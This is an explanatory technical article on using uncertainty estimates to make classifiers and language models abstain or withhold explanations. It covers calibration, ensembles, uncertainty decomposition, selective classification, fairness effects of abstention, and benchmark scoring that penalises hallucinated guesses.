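# Constraining model outputs and explanations with uncertainty estimates

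## What is constrained, and by which uncertainty

In machine learning, an uncertainty estimate is a number, computed for each input, that should be higher where the model, or an explanation of the model, is more likely to be wrong. Systems usually display this number, but they can also use it to control what the user sees. An image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes) can pass its least certain cases to a person. A program that filters a language model's answer can remove the least certain claims. A tool that explains a model's predictions can withhold an explanation that would probably mislead.

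How well this works depends first of all on the number, and there are several ways to get one.

### Where the number comes from

A neural network classifier outputs one probability per class, and one minus the largest of them can serve as an uncertainty estimate that takes almost no extra computation. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, calls these raw probabilities unreliable because they are miscalibrated. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that prompted this concern. Developers can fit a single scaling factor on held-out examples, which corrects the remaining miscalibration well and takes little computation.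 But this only corrects confidence on familiar kinds of data, so a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

Ensembles cope better with unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble is a set of models for the same task, typically one network design trained several times from different random starting weights. The disagreement among its members serves as the uncertainty estimate. The members should agree where the training data determine the answer, but can disagree elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard, though their lead over other methods narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. An ensemble of five, a common choice, needs five times the training, memory and computation of a single model.

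Random dropout is a substitute that takes less compute. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training so that they do not depend too heavily on one another. If it stays on at prediction time, running the same input through the network many times gives a spread of predictions. Because all those passes are variations on one solution, the method tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data. The spread also depends on the dropout rate.

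The Bayesian approach has the best theoretical credentials. It replaces the single trained setting of the network's weights with a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible settings given the training data. The prediction is then an average over all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly except for the simplest networks. Common approximations concentrate around one good setting and miss very different ones that fit the data as well. This is the leading explanation of why Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse than plain ensembles in benchmarks.

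Uncertainty is harder to estimate in language models because many wordings carry the same meaning. For example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability of one answer. Some methods therefore sample several answers and measure how far their meanings agree. Others prompt the model to state its confidence in words.

### Noise and ignorance

A model's uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from noisy or ambiguous data, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, quote the example of a weather forecaster. She may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may put it at 20% with little confidence because she has few data.

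The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, which measures in bits how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For a prediction p it is H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), with the sum running over the classes c. A certain prediction has entropy 0, and an even split between two classes has entropy 1 bit. For an ensemble with predictions p₁ to p_M, the decomposition is:

- total uncertainty = H((p₁ + … + p_M)/M), the entropy of the averaged prediction
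- aleatoric uncertainty = (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M))/M, the average entropy of the members
- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

If one member were known to be right, only the uncertainty in its own prediction would remain. So averaging that uncertainty over the members gives the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total comes from not knowing which member is right. This remainder is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members agree.

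Two-member ensembles choosing between two classes make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so total uncertainty is always 1 bit, and a rule based only on the total treats all four cases alike. When both models give 50/50, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric because their predictions are the same. When one gives 100/0 and the other 0/100, all of it is epistemic because neither prediction is uncertain on its own and at least one must be wrong.

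The kind of uncertainty may not matter much for a rule that only withholds doubtful answers, because both kinds produce errors. It matters more when deciding what to do after an answer is withheld. Handing a blurred photograph to a person may not help if the blur is the problem, but an expert may easily recognize something rare in a sharp photograph. The distinction also matters for explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses it in deciding when to reject an explanation. The paper places high aleatoric uncertainty where many training examples lie close together with conflicting labels, and high epistemic uncertainty where examples are sparse.

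The decomposition is less reliable than its arithmetic suggests. In the 60/40 row the two models favour different classes, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the measure even ranks states of knowledge wrongly. A learner that knows nothing about a yes-or-no outcome, and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.28 bits. A learner that has narrowed the probability down to either 0 or 1 gets a full bit, although it knows more. The aleatoric part can also be wrong, since it is an average over beliefs that may be mistaken. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that with a finite training set, the two terms only estimate how much uncertainty further data would remove and how much would remain,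 and that these estimates can be far off.

Experiments support the critics. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88, so sorting cases by one gives nearly the same order as sorting by the other. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work reporting that existing epistemic estimators perform close to chance once the data contain more than trivial noise.

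Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they could calculate the right answer, and ran 17 methods on them. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the expected error of the model in use, because they missed its bias. If every model in an ensemble is too simple for the task, they can all give the same wrong answer. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty will then be low, so a rule that withholds outputs when the models differ can let the wrong answer through. Choosing a better estimator is also difficult, since *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the usual tests identify different methods as best.

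These estimates can still be useful, but the label "epistemic" is weak evidence that a method has isolated uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. A better check is how the errors change when the estimate is used.

### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An operator withholds the model's answers to the 200 least certain cases, which include 70 of the errors. Coverage, the share of cases that still get an answer, falls to 80%. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, falls from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%. However, 130 of the withheld answers were correct, and all 200 withheld cases must be handled by somebody else or go without an answer.

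Withholding 200 cases at random would have removed about 20 errors and left the risk at 10%. A perfect uncertainty estimate would have withheld only the 100 wrong answers, giving zero risk at 90% coverage. Real estimates fall between these two, and varying the cut-off traces a risk–coverage curve that shows where. A low error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, since a model can achieve one by answering only the easiest tenth of its cases.

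The curve depends only on how the cases are ranked by confidence. A model whose confidence is too high everywhere can still rank its cases correctly, and will then withhold the same 200. Calibration matters when the operator treats the confidence as the probability of being correct and sets a rule such as "answer only above 95%". Choosing the cut-off on a calibration set, which consists of held-out examples with known answers, is safer, but it works only if new cases resemble those examples.

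### Explanations and their own uncertainty

Many explanations of single predictions use feature attribution, which scores each input feature's influence on the prediction. Most examples in this literature use LIME or SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. LIME first describes the input as parts that are present or absent, such as words in a text or patches in a picture. It then generates thousands of copies with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It fits the formula to those outputs, with a cap on how many parts the formula may include, and the coefficients serve as the explanation. In one illustration, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache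 counting for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as retro. An explanation made of image patches fails in this case because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one by one, and records how much the expected prediction changes each time. Since the order usually matters, a feature's score is its average contribution over all orders.

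Suppose a loan model's average approval probability is 0.30. It becomes 0.50 if only the applicant's income is known, 0.40 if only the debt is known, and 0.90 with both. Income contributes 0.20 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes after debt, so its score is 0.35. Debt contributes 0.10 or 0.40, so its score is 0.25. The scores add up to 0.60, exactly the distance from 0.30 to 0.90. In general, with F the set of all features and f(S) the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, the score of feature i is

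φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so in practice programs often sample.

Sampling adds its own uncertainty, so two runs of LIME on the same input and model can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to this noise because it weights samples by their closeness to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and argues that the uncertainty is too important to overlook. In *Uncertainty in XAI*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) trace variation in explanations to the input, the model and the explanation method.

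Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the training data or the random seed changes slightly. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually relies on. A method that makes explanations more stable does not necessarily make them more faithful. A tool that gave every loan applicant the same explanation scores would be perfectly stable but useless. And where a model's decision depends on a small difference in income, a faithful explanation has to change with that difference, which is presumably why Chiaburu and colleagues ask for explanations to be robust to small changes only if the model itself is robust.

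### What the estimate can act on

The crudest constraint is abstention: the system withholds its answer, or passes the case to a person or another system. If the output has parts, as a paragraph of factual claims does, the system can delete the doubtful ones and keep the rest. Other constraints apply only to the explanation. The system can withhold it, recalculate it using more computation, or give less weight to features whose values are unreliable, such as a reading from a noisy sensor. Developers can also change the training so that the finished model yields more stable explanations. Each of these measures reduces coverage, detail or accuracy, or adds computing time, and can cause harm in unexpected places. For every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, Cresswell gave examples of each harming the other.

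*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of explanation methods that take account of uncertainty, provides a scheme that can include all of these measures. Its abstract lists three uses of uncertainty: assessing trustworthiness, "constraining models or explanations", and communicating the uncertainty itself. These categories vary within the survey. Elsewhere it puts selecting or weighting explanations in one group and training or constraining them in another, which would separate down-weighting features from training for stability. The conclusion describes the second use as improving training data to make models more accurate.

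The scheme is based on 46 papers. The survey searched two databases in April 2025 and started from 184 papers, 79 of which were read in full. It included only peer-reviewed work and, in borderline cases, only papers in which a quantified uncertainty enters the explanation itself. This rule excludes most research on models that simply abstain, so although abstention fits the phrase "constraining models", the survey is poor evidence about how well it works.

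Most of the 46 reviewed papers judged explanations indirectly, by the model's performance or by how much the explanation varied under small changes, and they reported calibration, coverage and stability inconsistently. Model accuracy is a poor measure of explanation quality because a model can improve while its explanations get no better. Only a few studies, typically in healthcare or human–computer interaction, considered whether people could interpret or trust the explanations. Chiaburu and colleagues suspect that faithfulness and stability are popular measures simply because they are easy to compute. Users would probably first ask whether to be warier of an explanation when the model lacks knowledge or when the data are noisy, and Löfström and colleagues leave that question open.

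## Image classifiers that decline uncertain cases

Whether an image classifier should decline a case depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how bad an abstention is compared with an error. C. K. Chow studied this trade-off for character recognition in papers published in 1957 and 1970, and the resulting rule has a short derivation.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the class that the classifier favours is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining costs c regardless. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, which gives the rule:

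answer only if p ≥ 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Classifying an image with p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 for abstaining. With p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so the classifier should abstain. Only the ratio of the loss from abstaining to the loss from an error matters, so c is also 0.2 if a misread scan costs $1,000 and a specialist's second look costs $200.

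The rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for every image, so no other rule has a lower expected total loss. This holds only if p is the true probability of being right. If a network reports 80% on images that it gets right only 65% of the time, the rule accepts them at an expected loss of 0.35 each, when the loss from abstaining would have been 0.2. Operators may also find it hard to assign a loss to abstentions, so researchers usually report the results for every possible cut-off.

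### Reading the risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Suppose a classifier labels ten images, ranked from its most to its least confident prediction, and gets the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong.

| Coverage | Risk with this ranking | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
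| 100% | 30% | 30% |

When the classifier answers every case (full coverage), the risk is its ordinary error rate. With a useful confidence ranking, the risk falls as the classifier answers fewer cases, though not always smoothly. In this example, reducing coverage from 80% to 60% withholds two correct answers, so the error rate among the remaining answers rises.

The last column assumes a ranking that puts every correct answer ahead of every error. Even then, any eight answers include at least one error because only seven are correct. For a classifier with accuracy a, the lowest possible risk is zero up to coverage a, and 1 − a/φ at any higher coverage φ. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between this ideal curve and the actual one the selective classification gap.

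The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) computes the area by averaging the risk after one answer, after two, and so on up to all of them. The area is 0.096 for the ten images and would be 0.065 with a perfect ranking. The difference, 0.031, is the excess area. The excess area is often the fairer measure of an abstention rule, because the plain area also improves with the classifier's accuracy.

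### A threshold or a trained rejection head

The simplest design adds a confidence threshold to a trained classifier. Developers train the network as usual, without an option to decline. They then run it on held-out images, record a confidence score for each (usually the largest class probability), and find the threshold that gives the coverage they want, meaning the share of images the system answers. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the score that a fifth of the held-out images fall below. The system then answers only when an image's score reaches the threshold. Developers can choose a threshold for coverage without labels, but they need labels to measure the error rate. Other methods add a statistical guarantee on that error rate.

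The threshold for declining an image has to be set on held-out images, because networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) used the training images to set a threshold at which the classifier should answer 75% of images, but it answered only 64% of the test images.

SelectiveNet learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. The SelectiveNet paper compares this to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and therefore studies only the five easiest topics. A network allowed during training to skip a fifth of its cases could likewise devote its capacity to the rest.

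The network has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head f gives the class. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers if this number is high enough. An auxiliary head h also predicts the class, but only during training. For m training images, with ℓ the loss on a single prediction and t the target coverage, the loss is built up as follows:

- coverage: φ(g) = (1/m) Σ g(xᵢ)
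- selective risk: r(f, g) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) / φ(g)
- auxiliary risk: r(h) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)
- total loss: L = α [r(f, g) + λ max(0, t − φ(g))²] + (1 − α) r(h)

A low value of g reduces an image's weight in the selective risk, so the network can lower its loss by giving low values to images it tends to misclassify. Without a further constraint, it could select just a few very easy images. The squared term prevents this by penalizing coverage below the target, but not above it. With λ = 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, a coverage of 60% against a target of 70% adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 to the loss.

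The auxiliary head has to classify every image, including those the selection head would skip. Without it, the network would focus on part of the training set before learning useful visual features, and would overfit to the wrong part. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the two parts of the loss equal weight (α = 0.5). After training, they set the cut-off for the selection head's output, g, on held-out images.

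### How much the trained head added

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with a threshold applied to a standard network, both using the VGG-16 design. The datasets included CIFAR-10 and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. The table shows the percentage of given answers that were wrong, averaged over three runs.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10, threshold | CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet | Cats and dogs, threshold | Cats and dogs, SelectiveNet |
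|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| 85% | 1.78 | 1.43 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the plain network made 679 errors when it answered everything. At 80% coverage, with 80% of the images answered, a simple threshold left about 84 errors and SelectiveNet about 69. Most of the reduction therefore came from abstaining, which the threshold already allows. On photographs of house numbers, the two methods performed equally well at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet did slightly better at lower coverage. Random dropout with 100 passes per image beat the threshold only on cats and dogs, at 85% and 80% coverage.

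These numbers also determine where Chow's rule puts the cut-off. Going from 100% to 95% coverage withholds five images in every hundred, about half of which are errors. The next three groups of five have error rates of about 34%, 22% and 13%. With c = 0.2, abstaining lowers the total loss only if the withheld images are wrong more than 20% of the time, so the rule sets coverage at about 85%. The total loss is then about 4.5 per hundred images, compared with 6.8 for answering everything. Cutting coverage to 80% would lower the error rate further but raise the total loss to 4.8.

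SelectiveNet's lead did not hold up well. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) compared methods by how many images they could classify at a fixed error rate. With a 2% error target on CIFAR-10, the plain threshold classified 75.1% of the images, while SelectiveNet classified 73.0% and made slightly more errors. SelectiveNet did better in one of the six comparisons, the strictest target on house numbers. In SelectiveNet's original results, the network trained for 90% coverage had an error rate of 0.79% at 80% coverage, while the one trained for 80% had 0.86%. The difference is within the noise, but it doesn't support the idea that a network should specialize in its target coverage.

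Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the selection mechanism by taking networks trained with such mechanisms, ignoring the learned selection scores, and putting a threshold on the ordinary classification scores instead. This worked better at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, without extra computation. They concluded that much of the earlier gain came from training that produced a better classifier, not from a better choice of what to reject. A classifier that makes fewer errors lowers the whole risk–coverage curve even if its ranking is no better.

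*Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Methods with an extra selection head generally improved when softmax confidence (the largest class probability) replaced the head for selecting cases. The paper's own training method also made the classifier 1% more accurate at full coverage, so it is again unclear how much of the method's gain comes from better selection.

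### What limits the curve

Rabanser and Papernot break the gap to a perfect ranking into parts. At any coverage φ, they show that

gap(φ) ≤ ε_noise + ε_capacity + ε_ranking + ε_sample + ε_other.

The noise term covers images so ambiguous that even an ideal classifier would get them wrong. The capacity term is large when the network is too simple for the task. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting images the network is less likely to get right than ones it declines. The sample term comes from measuring on a finite test set and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the set's size. The last term covers imperfect training and changes in the data. The terms interact. For example, a larger network often ranks images better as well, so the sum is more useful for finding what to fix than for measuring exactly how much each one contributes.

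In the experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs, while images that human labellers disagreed about lowered the curve. The most practically useful finding is that calibration cannot move the curve unless it changes how the images are ranked by confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number, can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100, it made the probabilities considerably more accurate but barely changed the gap between the actual and ideal curves. Calibration methods that group confidences into a few bins can even do harm, because images in the same bin become tied.

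Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Averaging several networks changes the ranking because images on which they disagree move down. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve.

Combining several uncertainty scores does not always separate errors from correct answers better than using one. Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each score rated a random error as more uncertain than a random correct answer. Softmax confidence did so 92.3% of the time. A distance score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the typical one for its predicted class, did so 82.2% of the time. Combining the two with entropy gave 88.1%, worse than confidence alone. Because this was a single training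 run with a deliberately crude distance, it is weak evidence about more refined distance methods. It does show that a simple confidence threshold is still a strong baseline in 2026, at least on images like those in the training data.

### When the images change

Declining uncertain cases works less well on unfamiliar images. Rabanser and Papernot applied increasingly severe corruptions to CIFAR-10 images and tested a cancer classifier on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. The curve fell further below the ideal as the change grew stronger. The classifiers had become confident in wrong answers, so withholding the uncertain cases no longer filtered out the errors.

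In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) put simple classifiers on top of 16 pretrained image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers, and tested them on four sets of satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% raised accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew, and for the most overconfident encoders, dropping those images lowered accuracy. The excess area rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest. Under the heaviest cloud, the classifiers still answered nearly every image, although their mean accuracy had dropped to 15%.

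Standard fixes for miscalibration helped little. After temperature scaling on clean images, the satellite-trained encoders still had an average miscalibration of 0.40 under moderate cloud. Ensembles helped somewhat under moderate cloud but increased one encoder's miscalibration under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model, roughly halved miscalibration under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The corruptions were simulated and the encoders stayed fixed, so real weather or full retraining might give different results. Still, an operator who tests an abstention rule only on clean images can badly overestimate how well it prevents errors.

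Lehmann and colleagues think it more promising to base abstention on signals other than the model's confidence, such as distances between internal representations. Gogulapati's poor result for distance does not count against this, because that experiment contained no shifted images. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* instead proposes confidence scores based on the network's raw output scores, called logits, because softmax-based scores are sensitive to the logits' scale.

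*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary changes in the data unless it makes assumptions about those changes or declines some cases. Rejectron, an algorithm from 2020, searches for classifiers that agree on the original data but disagree on the new data, and declines the cases where they disagree. In principle, this protects against confident errors because it doesn't rely on a single network's confidence. However, it needs a sample of the new data, and it may have to decline much of that data if the changes are large.

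### Groups that abstention can harm

A rule can work well on average and still fail for some of the people it affects. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes along with the right answer:

- CelebA: hair colour in portraits, with gender as the cue
- Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird, with a water or land background as the cue
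- CheXpert-device: fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the presence of a support device such as a chest tube as the cue
- CivilComments: toxic comments, with mentions of Christianity as the cue
- MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another, with negation words as the cue

They grouped each dataset's examples by correct label and cue, so that waterbirds on land, for example, formed one group. They trained standard networks without group labels, set a threshold on softmax confidence, and measured each group's accuracy as they raised the threshold.

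As the classifier abstained more, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the group that started lowest often did not. On CelebA, that group's accuracy fell. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, it rose slowly. When the classifier went from answering every case to answering half, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Random dropout gave similar results.

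Jones and colleagues also built a baseline with the same overall numbers of right and wrong answers, selected without regard to group. The real thresholds did substantially worse than this baseline for the worst group, so that group's higher initial error rate does not fully explain the disparity.

Declining cases below a confidence threshold does not remove errors made with high confidence. A network that has learned to look for chest tubes may predict with high confidence that a patient without one has no fluid around the lungs. If the patient does have fluid, the classifier will give the wrong answer instead of declining the case. Such patients may be undiagnosed and untreated, so the X-ray matters most for them.

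A simple model shows how a higher threshold can lower accuracy. Give each prediction a signed confidence, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, with a larger size for greater confidence. A threshold τ removes everything between −τ and τ. If a group's signed confidences follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ratio of right to wrong answers at confidence τ is

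exp(2μτ/σ²).

The ratio grows with confidence when μ is positive, so a higher threshold helps. If μ is negative, the ratio shrinks as confidence rises, and the most confident answers are the least reliable.

Suppose 90% of images belong to a group with μ = 1.5, the rest to a group with μ = −0.5, and σ is 1 for both. A threshold of 1 raises the large group's accuracy from 93% to 99% and lowers the small group's from 31% to 18%. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to about 95%, so an operator who looks only at the average would miss the small group's decline. Coverage is 70% for the large group and 38% for the small one.

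Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for a wide family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or above and steadily worsens it otherwise. This fits CelebA, where the worst group starts below 50%. It does not explain the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the worst groups start above 50% but have asymmetric distributions.

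### Remedies and their limits

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a network to minimize the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst, instead of the average loss. At full coverage, when the resulting networks classified every image, their accuracies were much more similar across groups. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the same rate as in the group-blind comparison, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs a group label for every training example, so developers have to know in advance which groups to protect and have the data to identify them.

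Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee that all groups get answers equally often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty tends to be higher for under-represented groups, so a classifier that uses an uncertainty threshold declines more of their cases. They may be better off than with the classifier's answer if a careful expert reviews the declined cases, but worse off if those cases wait in a long queue.

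Changing the confidence score can narrow this difference in coverage, but the effect depends on the data. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) examines three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. A common confidence score is the difference between the two highest class logits. When the models answered 80% of Waterbirds images using this score, coverage for the group they answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using the top logit alone cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The gap arises because the difference between logits partly measures the background. Swapping the backgrounds showed that this difference is larger when bird and background match.

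On NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change narrowed the gap by at most 4.3 points and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues compared the results on both datasets with a simple baseline that mixes random noise into the original score, which evens out coverage by making abstention more arbitrary. The top logit beat this baseline on Waterbirds, but on NICO++, for one of the three models, the baseline could match or beat it on both coverage gap and error. Any proposal for fairer abstention should have to beat this baseline, because abstaining at random can easily equalize coverage.

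Other methods learn when to abstain while explicitly requiring balance across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check balance only across broad groups, which can hide disparities within them, and that confidence thresholds affect small subgroups especially badly. It proposes settling uncertain cases in a small subgroup with evidence from the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This should spare small groups needless abstentions, but it assumes that the broader group is a good guide to the smaller one. That assumption would be risky in Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land are difficult because they differ from most waterbirds. In favour of abstention, the paper also cites a result that a classifier that has to answer every case cannot always meet some fairness criteria,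 such as equal error rates across groups.

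## Language models that decline to answer

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", so it needs no special output for abstaining. How often it abstains depends partly on how developers train and score it, and the usual scoring discourages abstaining.

### A score that makes guessing unprofitable

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so models get higher average scores by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this is one reason models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviews give no credit for abstaining, and the other gives partial credit.

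The proposed correction is to write a confidence threshold t into each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

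This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, and some school exams have long penalized errors in the same way. The new element is that the question states the penalty for an error. If the penalty is hidden, models cannot adapt to it, so a high penalty favors models that abstain often and a low penalty favors models that rarely abstain. When the penalty is stated, evaluators can test whether the same model abstains more as the penalty rises.

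Abstention would still be necessary with more accurate models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that learning to predict the next word produces errors even if the training text contains none. In a simplified setting, the error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This result applies to well-calibrated models before any further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid such errors by abstaining.

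### How models behave when errors cost points

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below the zero that a program would get by always writing "I don't know".

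Accuracy alone can hide differences in how often models give wrong answers. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate one. It had scored lower before because it declined questions that it would sometimes have guessed correctly.

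AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, also subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The wide spread suggests that leading models of one generation can differ greatly in how readily they guess.

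### Training the model or adding a selector

Developers can build abstention into the model or leave it to a separate program. This resembles the choice between SelectiveNet and a plain threshold for image classifiers.

Abstention training changes the model itself, teaching it both what to answer and when to decline. R-Tuning has the model answer its training questions, then trains it to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depending on whether its answer was right. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

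A selector leaves the model alone. The model always writes an answer, a scoring step estimates whether the answer is right, and the system shows it only if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers commonly use one of four scores:

- the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer
- P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true
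- semantic entropy, for which the model answers the question several times and the program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups
- a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict correctness from the model's internal activations

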